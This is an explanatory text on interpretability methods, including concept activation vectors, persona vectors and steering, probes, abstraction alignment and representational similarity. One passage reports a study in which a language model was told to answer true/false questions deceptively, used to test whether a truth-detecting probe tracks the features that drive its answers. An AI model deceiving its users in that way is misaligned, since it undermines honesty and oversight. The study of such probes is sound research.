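A concept spread over several units can still correspond to a direction. If a layer had only two units, each image would be a point on a plane, and moving in the "striped" direction might mean raising the first unit a little and the second a lot. Real layers have many more units, but the geometry is the same. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), a method that finds such a direction and checks whether moving along it would change the output. To test whether "striped" matters to the prediction "zebra", an analyst:

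1. collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs;
2. records the activations that both sets produce in one layer;
3. fits a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the two sets, and takes the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the striped side;
4. calculates, for each zebra image, whether a tiny step along that vector would raise the network's score for "zebra";
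5. reports the share of zebra images for which it would.

Let f(x) be the layer's activations for image x, h the network's score for "zebra" as a function of those activations, and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of image x to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where ∇h lists how fast the zebra score rises as each unit's activation rises. With two units, v might be (0.6, 0.8). If raising the first unit increases the zebra score at a rate of 2 and raising the second reduces it at a rate of 1, then S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and the image counts as positive. If 80 of 100 zebra images are positive, the TCAV score is 0.8.

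The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image scores 1. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. Kim and colleagues mention that an analyst could use the size of S instead of its sign.

Any two sets of photographs will produce a vector, even if both are random. To rule out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues refit the classifier, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, the value at which a step along the vector raises the output as often as it lowers it. "Striped" passes if its scores cluster around 0.8, but the analyst discards the result if they vary between 0.2 and 0.8 and average about 0.5. In one layer of a widely used image classifier, "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed the test.

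The test is fairly easy to pass. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 would be statistically significant, though the concept would hardly matter. The test also cannot detect a problem with the striped photographs, because they stay the same in every run.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks when they already knew roughly how much each one relied on a concept. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to estimate how much it had relied on the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mostly on the picture regardless of how reliable the captions were, and TCAV scored the picture higher than the caption. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions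 rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people looked at saliency maps from two of these networks, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. These people did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment is stronger evidence against saliency maps than for TCAV's usefulness to people.

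The method can also reveal associations that nobody put in the labels. With only 30 photographs per concept, it showed that "female" was highly relevant to "apron" and that "arms" mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. In a model that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease had a fairly high score for the grade "mild". The model often graded mild cases as moderate, and a doctor who saw the scores said she would like to tell it to give these aneurysms less weight for the mild grade. The scores let her criticize the model in medical terms, which is hard to do with a heatmap. They do not prove on their own that the aneurysms caused the errors.

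### Trait directions in language models

Researchers can find directions for a language model's character traits in a similar way. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced these directions as *persona vectors* in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. For a trait such as sycophancy, the researcher writes prompts that bring it out and prompts that suppress it, and has the model answer the same questions under both. An LLM judge scores each answer for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researcher keeps only answers whose scores clearly fit the prompt used. The persona vector v is the average activation for answers with the trait minus the average for answers without it.

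To measure the trait in a new situation, the researcher projects the new activation a onto the vector:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the vector's length. If the averages are (3, 5) with the trait and (0, 1) without it, v is (3, 4) and its length is 5. A new activation of (2, 1) gives (2 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 2. An activation of (−1, 0.5) gives −0.2, slightly towards the opposite of the trait. The projection is available before the model has written a word, so it can serve as a forecast.

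The forecast's accuracy depends on the trait being predicted. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had one language model write system prompts (the standing instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour) that called for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, and compared those levels with the projections in another model. R², the share of variation that a straight line accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, about 0.56 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

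These figures show that the projection tracks the prompt's instructions, which the chatbot may not follow. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) compared projections with rated behaviour by having a model play economic games under prompts that encouraged altruism or self-interest. Prompts for altruism raised both the projection and the altruism rating that an LLM judge gave the answers, and games with higher ratings also had higher projections. But prompts for self-interest gave about the same ratings and projections as no prompt. The model may be selfish by default, or selfishness may have its own direction instead of being the opposite end of the altruism direction.

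### Showing the readings to users

*Neural Transparency* also tested whether ordinary people could use such readings. Karny and colleagues asked 80 people to write a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predict how strongly the chatbot would show various traits. Before chatting with it, about half saw the projections in a circular chart, and the rest saw only definitions of the traits.

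People's predictions, made before anyone saw the chart, correlated with the projections for all 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. But for 11 of those traits, the average prediction differed significantly from the projections. People expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the projections indicated. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the study, Pataranutaporn describes this as people incorrectly predicting their chatbot's personality. The study doesn't establish that, because it compared the predictions with the projections and not with the chatbots' behaviour. The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers scaled the projections. They divided each one by the highest value they could produce with artificial prompts, so a more extreme artificial prompt would have lowered all the scores and made the same users look more optimistic.

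People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, but it did not change what they made. They wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, against 1.58 in the other group, and their final chatbots had similar projected traits. They reported more trust in the chatbot, 5.60 against 5.13 out of 7. This is weak evidence that the chart increased trust, because they started out slightly more trusting and the increase did not differ significantly between the groups. More trust would not necessarily be good if the chatbot is sycophantic. Pataranutaporn concludes in the interview that transparency alone is not enough.

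A chatbot's character can also change as people talk to it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked a direction for the default assistant character and found that models moved furthest from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy but stayed within its normal range when coding. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), a follow-up with 246 people, therefore updated the chart after every message. It used a larger model and six traits, and R² against the requested level was at least 0.90 for each trait.

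After a ten-minute chat, participants rated the chatbot's traits, and the researchers measured the gap between these ratings and the average projections. Seeing a chart narrowed the gap by 0.36 standard deviations, and the updated chart narrowed it by 0.32 more than a fixed one. Karny and colleagues argue that participants were not simply reading off the answer, since they had to combine many readings into one judgement. However, the study treated those same readings as correct.

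One participant chose to ignore the chart, described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the maximum empathy rating, 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The projection had been negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. The study treats this as a large error by the user, although it notes that the replies read as supportive. If empathy in a chatbot means how it treats the person it is talking to, the projection may have been wrong instead. In the first session, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were further from the projections after they had talked to the chatbot than before. This could also be due to errors in either the ratings or the projections. Independent ratings of the replies would be needed to tell which were wrong.

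### Concepts left out and concepts mixed together

All three methods measure only the concepts an analyst thinks to test. Network Dissection cannot name a unit after a concept that nobody labelled, and TCAV would not have revealed the ink in the dermoscopic images unless someone had collected pictures of ink. Methods that use a language model to describe each feature don't need a fixed list of concepts, but they need their own checks. With persona vectors, the analyst also chooses the opposite of each trait. The chart in *Neural Transparency* labels a negative empathy score "unempathetic", which assumes that empathetic and unempathetic are opposite ends of one line. Sun and Zhang's results for altruism suggest that such an assumption can be wrong.

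Concepts that occur together are also hard to separate. Kim and colleagues note that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that point in similar directions. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the CEO photographs.

TCAV can give a high score to a concept that the network ignores. For example, a layer might have one unit for stripes and another for grass, in a network whose zebra score depends only on grass, so that ∇h = (0, 1). If many of the analyst's striped photographs show zebras on grass, the vector for "striped" might be (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for every image, and "striped" gets a perfect TCAV score of 1. The significance test would not detect this, because the striped photographs contain grass in all 500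 runs. Kim and colleagues suggest training the classifier to separate related concepts directly, for example striped from dotted and meshed textures. That removes what the textures have in common, but it would remove the grass only if the dotted and meshed photographs contained as much of it. Single concept vectors also do not show how a network arranges related concepts.

### Present but not used

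A concept can also be present in a network's activations without affecting the output. Researchers look for a concept in the activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict the concept from them, like the one in TCAV's third step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, gives three reasons why an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the concept. The probe may have detected something correlated with the concept, such as how common a word is instead of its part of speech. Later layers may not use the information. And a sufficiently flexible probe can do well by exploiting noise. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one precaution, which is to give words random labels and test whether the probe can learn those too. If it can, its accuracy on the real labels may be due to memorising words.

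How accurately a probe can read a concept from a layer does not always show how much the network uses the concept there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but replacing those parts no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from them.

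Network Dissection and persona-vector projections both measure a concept's presence in the network. TCAV goes further by estimating how the output would respond to a change in the concept's direction, but it covers only a tiny step, and the grass example shows that this step may not isolate the concept.

### Changing the direction and watching the output

The causal test is to change the activations along the direction and measure how the model's behaviour changes. One version removes the concept. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used a probe to find a direction, deleted it from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. A probe's accuracy was a poor predictor of the size of that change.

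*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to a probe that detects whether a statement is true. The researchers told a language model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They split its activations into thousands of narrower features and ranked these both by how closely they matched the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from breaking it. The contrast was weaker, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. This is a small study of one model, but it suggests that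 much of what makes a probe accurate may have little to do with the model's answer.

Another version, called *steering*, adds the direction during generation by replacing each activation a with a + βv, where β sets the strength. In Sun and Zhang's experiment, the model had $100 and could give any part of it to another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector at β = 3, so the vector affected decisions as well as words. Any large disturbance will change the output, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues also steered with random and shuffled vectors as controls. Using more than one judge also helps. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that three judge models from different companies all found that traits became stronger as steering increased.

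Steering away from altruism worked less well. Mild negative steering made the model slightly more selfish, but below β = −2 it began to offer more money again in two of the games. At high strengths in either direction, answers became less coherent, and the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model's words could also contradict its actions. With a vector for forgiveness, the model talked about rebuilding confidence in small steps in a game about broken trust, and the judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but it sent less money to the player who had betrayed it. A researcher who relied on the judge alone would have concluded that the vector worked.

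Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from a model at many points in its training. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (1 means the same direction, and unrelated vectors are near 0), yet they could still steer the finished model. If quite different directions can produce the same trait, steering with one of them does not establish that the model uses it to represent the trait.

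Removing a concept comes closer to testing how the network normally uses it, but only if the removal is complete and selective, as Tiwari and colleagues note. If the network also stores the concept elsewhere, the output may stay the same even though the network relies on it. The output may also change because the deleted direction contained something besides the concept. Deleting the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the zebra network would lower its score for "zebra" by removing some of the grass, and an analyst could easily take the drop as proof that the network relied on stripes.

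## Comparing a model's groupings of concepts with human ones

A driving system that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still behave sensibly, because drivers treat both as vehicles, but one that mistakes a truck for the sky may drive into the truck. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction Alignment* that mistakes of the second kind have caused accidents. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally. TCAV would not distinguish them either, because it tests one concept at a time and doesn't show whether a network treats trucks as more like buses than like the sky.

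Comparing a model's groupings with human ones requires a record of how people group concepts. Angie Boggust and her colleagues use existing hierarchies, such as a dictionary of word relations or a classification of diseases, and measure how much of a model's uncertainty the hierarchy accounts for.

### Adding probabilities up a hierarchy

In such a hierarchy, each concept links upwards to more general ones, as "poppy" does to "flower". The method has four steps:

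1. Match each answer the model can give to a concept in the hierarchy.
2. Run the model on an input and record its probability for every answer.
3. Place each probability on the matching concept.
4. Working upwards, add to each concept the values of the concepts directly below it.

The value of "flower" is then the model's total probability for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. Boggust and colleagues call the result a fitted abstraction graph. It shows the model's confidence at each level. For example, a model may split its probability between rose and tulip but still assign nearly all of it to "flower".

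They describe three photographs for which a classifier split its probability roughly 60/20/20. In the first, the split was over three species of tree. In the second, it was over shark, whale and dolphin, which belong to two groups, fish and aquatic mammals. In the third, it was over three unrelated groups, including elephants and mushrooms, perhaps because both are grey. *Abstraction match* distinguishes these cases by measuring how far the model's entropy falls from one level to the next.

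Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. For values v, it is

H = −Σ v ln v

which is 0 when one concept has all the probability. For 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, H = −0.6 ln 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.31 + 0.64 = 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the shark has the 0.6, the three photographs compare as follows:

| Probability split over | Entropy of classes | Values one level up | Entropy one level up | Abstraction match |
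|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tree species | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Shark, whale, dolphin | 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Three unrelated groups | 0.95 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

The score for a dataset is the average fall in entropy over its inputs. Boggust and colleagues also report the fall as a percentage of the lower level's entropy, which would be 100%, 29% and 0% here.

Neither version gives a score of zero to a model that has learned nothing. Suppose a classifier spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes, which people have sorted into 20 groups of five. Its entropy falls by 35%, from ln 100 = 4.61 to ln 20 = 3.00, so its abstraction match is 1.61 nats, higher than for the tree photograph. A useful control would be to shuffle the classes among the groups at random and recompute the score, since a real match should score higher than an arbitrary hierarchy.

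Two further measures use the same graph. *Subgraph preference* compares two regions of the hierarchy, such as specific and general answers. It is the share of inputs for which the highest value in one region exceeds the highest value in the other. If the highest specific value is 0.30 for "Alberta" and the highest general value is 0.25 for "Canada", the input counts towards the specific region.

*Concept co-confusion* finds pairs of concepts between which a model often divides its probability. It adds up the entropy of the pair's values over all inputs and divides by what the total would be if every split were 0.5/0.5. Values of 0.6 and 0.4 on a single input give 0.67/0.69 = 0.97, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47. Taken literally, the formula is flawed because a pair with values of 0.4 and 0 scores 0.53, although the model gave the second concept no probability. An analyst should therefore check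 the inputs behind a high score before concluding that the model confuses the two concepts.

### An image classifier's mistakes

Boggust and colleagues first applied the method to a small network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs whose 100 classes are already sorted into 20 groups. The network's accuracy was 67.7%. In nearly half of its decisions, it assigned a high probability to one class, or to one group once the probabilities of the group's classes were added up. These decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. Almost a quarter of decisions involved at least four separate concepts, and these accounted for half the mistakes.

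If "nearly half" means 50%, about 12% of the settled decisions were wrong, compared with about 53% of the rest. Boggust and colleagues infer that most of the network's mistakes are not harmless confusions between similar classes. But some of the difference in error rates may be unrelated to the hierarchy, because classifiers tend to be right more often when they are confident, and the settled decisions include those in which the network was confident in a single class. The error rate among decisions that settled only at the group level would be more informative. A settled decision can also be badly wrong if the network is confident in a class from an unrelated group.

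The results for particular groups are easier to interpret. On images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, merging those classes into "people" removed 74% of the network's uncertainty, compared with the 35% expected if the uncertainty were spread evenly over all classes. Merging the tree classes into "tree" also removed much of the uncertainty on images of trees. Someone who needed to detect people, but not to estimate their age or sex, could reasonably worry less about the network's errors on images of people.

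Other groups accounted for little of the uncertainty, including "medium mammals", "non-insect invertebrates" and "vehicles 2". The result for "vehicles 2" reflects a flaw in the hierarchy. CIFAR-100 has exactly five classes in every group, so it splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups, with buses and trains in one and streetcars in the other. If a network is uncertain whether an image shows a bus or a streetcar, that uncertainty doesn't count as falling within a group, though most people would find the confusion natural.

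The separation of sharks from whales rests on biology. Gills and blowholes are hard to see in a tiny photograph, so a network that has only photographs may well group large sea animals together. Boggust and colleagues suggest that an analyst who needs biological categories should find data that show the difference, while one who needs only visual categories could redraw the hierarchy. But if analysts move sharks next to whales after seeing the network confuse them, the score will rise even though the network hasn't changed. They should decide what the hierarchy is for first, or test the new version on another model.

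### Specific and general answers from language models

The same method can show whether a language model gives answers at a useful level of detail. A model asked for Claude Monet's profession should prefer "painter" to "worker", but if it is unsure, "artist" is better than a wrong guess such as "photographer". An existing benchmark, S-TEST, tests this with one specific and one general answer per question, such as "Alberta" and "Canada" for the location of Lake Louise Ski Resort.

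Boggust and colleagues replaced these pairs with regions of WordNet, a database that links words to more general and more specific ones. For occupations, this increased the number of concepts from two to more than 1,500, over nine levels. They tested five models from the BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 families, which are far older than the language models now in use, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the share of questions on which two of the models preferred the first option to the second:

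| Model and task | Specific label over general label | Any specific answer over any general one | Any correct answer over any wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, occupation | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| BERT-large, location | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| BERT-large, birthplace | 0.57 | 0.997 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2, occupation | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2, location | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, birthplace | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.20 |

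Boggust and colleagues conclude that language models have a strong preference for specific answers, which the older test did not detect. This fits the results for BERT and RoBERTa, but GPT-2 showed no such preference for occupations or locations. Some of the increases are also surprisingly large. If "Canada" is among the general answers, widening the comparison can change the result from general to specific for "Alberta" only if the model gives some place inside Alberta a higher probability than Canada. That seems unlikely for 40% of birthplace questions. Some general answers may have been missing from the graph, since WordNet is not a complete database of places.

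The last column needs similar care because it compares the best of a few correct answers with the best of all the other answers for that task in the dataset. A model could therefore score low while ranking a correct answer quite high. The wording of the comparison can change the conclusion even when the model's probabilities stay the same.

Three researchers who test or build benchmarks for language models also explored the results in an interactive display. They noticed that small probabilities on wrong but specific answers often added up to high confidence in a correct general one. For a musician known as Pooh-Man, for example, the model's top answer was "magician", but "artist" had a higher total and was correct. One researcher suggested a model could answer with the most specific concept whose total passes a chosen threshold. Another was surprised by the high co-confusion between "lawyer"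 and "painter". The researchers suspected this pairing came from the training data but had not yet checked.

### Auditing the labels of medical records

Researchers can also apply abstraction alignment to a dataset without a model. MIMIC-III is a collection of hospital records in which medical coders have labelled each stay with codes for diseases and procedures. Developers use it to train models that assign the codes automatically. The codes come from ICD-9, an international classification that groups specific conditions under broader ones, such as acute frontal sinusitis under acute respiratory infections. Boggust and colleagues placed the codes for 3,372 records on the ICD-9 hierarchy, which has 21,116 concepts on seven levels, and counted each code towards the broader categories above it.

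Two professional coders and two managers who oversee the use of ICD codes then compared the totals with their experience. As they expected, diabetes-related codes appeared together with high blood pressure. They were more concerned that pairs of vague codes, such as "other metabolic and immunity disorders" and "other and unspecified anemias", often appeared together. Coders are supposed to ask the doctor for details before using such a code, partly because insurers want those details. A model trained on these records could learn to use vague codes when a precise one is available. One coder also noticed that few codes concerned pregnancy and childbirth, and the managers worried that a model trained on the data would do poorly in specialist clinics.

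In this audit, the disagreement between the hierarchy and the data pointed to problems with both. The coders may have used "unspecified" too readily, but ICD-9 also made this easy, and the World Health Organization made codes more specific in the next edition. The experts could tell these problems apart because of their knowledge of how hospitals assign codes, which the co-confusion score does not contain.

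Only seven experts took part in the language-model and medical studies, in six interviews of 30 to 60 minutes. The studies show that specialists can use the method to find things that concern them. Boggust and colleagues did not compare the method with any other, so the coders might have found the same problems with a simple table of code frequencies.

### Whether confusion reveals a model's concepts

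When applied to a model, the method relies on the assumption that the model confuses things it represents as similar. A classifier with human-like groupings should mistake apples for other fruit more often than for motorcycles. Boggust and colleagues claim this only for patterns over many inputs, because a single photograph may contain two objects, in which case it is reasonable for the model to divide its probability between them.

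Even over many inputs, a network can confuse two classes for reasons other than a shared concept. If elephants and mushrooms are both grey blobs at 32 by 32 pixels, sharper photographs might end the confusion without any change to the network. Boggust and colleagues argue that the cause of the uncertainty doesn't matter, because the uncertainty reflects the model's decision boundaries and how the model will behave. That is a good reason to use the measure to predict mistakes on similar photographs, but a weaker reason to conclude that the network has a concept of "grey things".

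The amount of confusion also depends on how a network turns its raw scores into probabilities. Dividing all the scores by 2 first would spread the probability more widely and change the entropy at every level, without changing the network's top answer for any image. Comparisons between two models may therefore partly reflect which is more confident.

A lack of confusion is even less informative. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot measure a model's groupings where it is confidently correct. It also cannot do so where the model is confidently wrong. If a classifier is 99.9% sure that a truck is the sky, its entropy is close to 0 at every level, and both abstraction match and co-confusion will be near 0. The measures would therefore miss the mistake that motivates them. An analyst could catch it by recording how far up the hierarchy the wrong and right answers first share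 an ancestor.

### Comparing similarities instead of mistakes

Researchers can avoid relying on confusion by asking which things a model represents as similar, and whether people find the same things similar. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define *representational alignment* as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Their framework describes a typical study by five choices:

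- the data, such as a set of photographs;
- the systems, such as a person and a neural network;
- the measurements taken from each, such as similarity ratings and activations;
- the embeddings, which are the measurements after any conversion into a form that allows comparison;
- the alignment function, which turns the two embeddings into one score.

The measurements provide the model evidence and the human reference, and the alignment function compares them. A study may use the score only to measure alignment, to bring two systems into a shared space, or to make one more like the other. Boggust and colleagues place their own method in this framework, using a model's output probabilities as a proxy for its internal representations and the hierarchy as a proxy for people's.

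A model's outputs are an imperfect substitute for its representations, because two systems can behave identically while having different representations. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this to two sorting programs that produce the same list by different procedures. If two systems behave differently, either their representations differ or they use the same representations differently.

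A common way to compare representations is *representational similarity analysis*. For each system, the researcher lists how dissimilar each pair of items is, then correlates the two lists. Suppose people rate cat and dog as the closest pair, cat and truck as further apart, and dog and truck as furthest. If the distances between a network's activations have the same order, the Spearman rank correlation is 1. If the network puts cat closer to truck than to dog but still has dog and truck furthest apart, the correlation is 0.5. Because the analysis uses only the pattern of distances, the network's units don't need to correspond to anything in a person's head.

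The choice of alignment function can reverse the conclusion about whether two systems are similar. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its units to signal A and 1% to signal B, while another does the opposite. If linear regression were used to predict one system's activations from the other's, the two would appear identical, since each contains both signals. They would appear very different under representational similarity analysis, because signal A dominates the distances in one and signal B in the other. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues recommend trying several functions and checking whether the result holds. Some researchers also test their scores against people's judgements, as in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026).

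### Choosing the odd one out

People may use a similarity scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 5. In many studies, people instead see three pictures and pick the odd one out, which indicates that they consider the other two the most similar pair. For a model, the researcher calculates the similarity of each pair from the model's representations and takes the picture left out of the most similar pair as its choice.

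In *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025), Lampinen and Greff of Google DeepMind give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models choose the cat, apparently because background colour and texture make the fox and the starfish look alike. A network would choose the cat if its similarities were 0.7 for fox and starfish, 0.5 for fox and cat, and 0.3 for starfish and cat. A classifier with these similarities could still label all three animals correctly, so odd-one-out tests can detect unusual groupings even when there is no confusion for abstraction match to measure.

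Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a study later published in *Nature*, collected such choices from 473 people at three levels. Some triplets contained broadly different things, some contained things from a single category, and some tested the boundary between categories. They compared several vision models with these choices, before and after training the models to be more human-like:

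| Triplets | Before training | After training | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Before training, the weakest model barely beat the 33% expected from guessing on broad categories. This is plausible because an image classifier can learn to tell dogs from fish without representing both as animals. In one classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds. Still, several models did about as well as people at category boundaries.

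The *human ceiling* is the score people reach when compared with one another, but models can exceed it in this comparison. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues measured how often one person agreed with the majority of the others, and scored the models against the majority choice. If 62% of people choose the same item in each triplet, a typical person agrees with the majority about 62% of the time, while a model that always chooses that item scores 100%. A score of 68% therefore means that a model predicts the usual answer better than one person does, which doesn't make it more human than people are.

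To train the models, the researchers first fitted a small adapter to a strong vision model so that its similarities matched an older collection of human choices. They used this "teacher" to label a much larger set of triplets and trained the other models on those labels. The trained models also did better at other tasks. When they had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to get them wrong. These gains suggest that the training improved the models as well as their similarity scores. By contrast, Dembinsky and colleagues found that training for overlap between heatmaps and annotations could raise that score without much improving the model.

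Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also compared a model's uncertainty with people's. They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its three similarities, and used the time people took to answer as a proxy for theirs. For broad categories, the two were almost unrelated before training, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.18, but the correlation rose to about 0.5 afterwards.

Larger models don't necessarily do better. *Human alignment of neural network representations*, an earlier study of the same task, found that a vision model's size and architecture had essentially no effect on its agreement with people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that Google has since replaced. Both roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models, but did worse than the vision models trained on the teacher's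 labels.

People's odd-one-out choices can change with context, which the models in this study did not take into account. For example, people may group a lemon with a canary when thinking about colour and with an apple when thinking about food. The majority answer also hides differences between individuals and cultures, which makes it harder to decide whose categories a model should be compared with.

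### Typical and untypical members

A hierarchy like CIFAR-100's treats every member of a group as equal, but people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores such differences. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models reflect these differences. It compares the models with human judgments from psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people rated how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories.

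Shani and colleagues compared human categories with clusters derived from more than 40 language models. For each model, an algorithm sorted items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using the list of numbers with which the model represents each item. Shani and colleagues measured the match between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. The average score was about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which was as high as or higher than the scores of models 100 times its size.

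They then measured how close each item was to its category's name, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared this with the human typicality ratings. At the input layer, the rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. The correlation was even lower at the layers that sorted items best into categories. A model can therefore group both robins and penguins with birds without representing robins as more typical.

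This finding concerns representations, and a model may still answer correctly when asked which bird is more typical. The input layer also gives limited evidence, because a word's representation there does not yet depend on its context, but the later layers that Shani and colleagues tested did no better. They could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose representations are not public.

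Their explanation is that language models compress information more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories by adding the number of bits needed to distinguish the groups to the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. A lower total is better. Sorting eight items into two groups of four takes 1 bit, while leaving all eight separate takes 3 bits but reduces the distance to 0. The models' clusters had lower scores than the human categories. However, the clusters had an advantage from the start, because the clustering algorithm forms groups with small distances in the model's own representation, and people did not form their categories to fit that representation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about what models or people are optimised for. A better score also did not predict better performance on a general knowledge test.

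Studies of other kinds of words also find differences, but their results conflict on what reduces them. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the types of properties, such as sensory or social, that people and 21 language models produced for words, including abstract ones. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models were not reliably closer. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) compared representations of 213 emotion words and found better agreement in models with larger internal layers and those trained to follow instructions. Because the first study correlated types of properties and the second compared similarities between words, a model could improve on one measure without improving on the other.

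## Describing a network's features in words and scoring the descriptions

Network Dissection and hierarchies such as ICD-9 both use concepts chosen in advance. For language models, researchers often start from a feature of the network instead. They have another language model describe in words what the feature responds to, then measure how good the description is.

### Predicting activations from a description

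Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for the neurons (individual units) of GPT-2, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure:

1. Run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and ask for a short description.
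3. Give a second model, the simulator, only the description and a text, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

The real activations provide the evidence from the model, but no person provides a reference. The simulator is an LLM judge that stands in for a person who has read the description. Bills and colleagues therefore also checked whether people preferred the descriptions that scored well, and found that people did.

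Suppose a feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", an example that EleutherAI, a research group, uses in its discussion of scoring. The description is simply "the word 'stop'". Treating each word as one token, the result for one text might be:

| Token | please | don't | stop | the | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation (a) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activation (p) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

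The correlation is

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages, both 2 here. This gives 60/√(48 × 80) = 0.97, although the description omits the condition that "don't" or "won't" comes first. If the test also includes "the bus stop is closed", on which the feature is inactive, the simulator again predicts 10 for "stop". Over all ten tokens, the correlation falls to 0.62.

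The score therefore depends heavily on which texts are used. Random texts are the more natural test, but most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample may contain few activations to predict. Bills and colleagues reported higher scores on a mixture of random and top-activating texts than on random texts alone.

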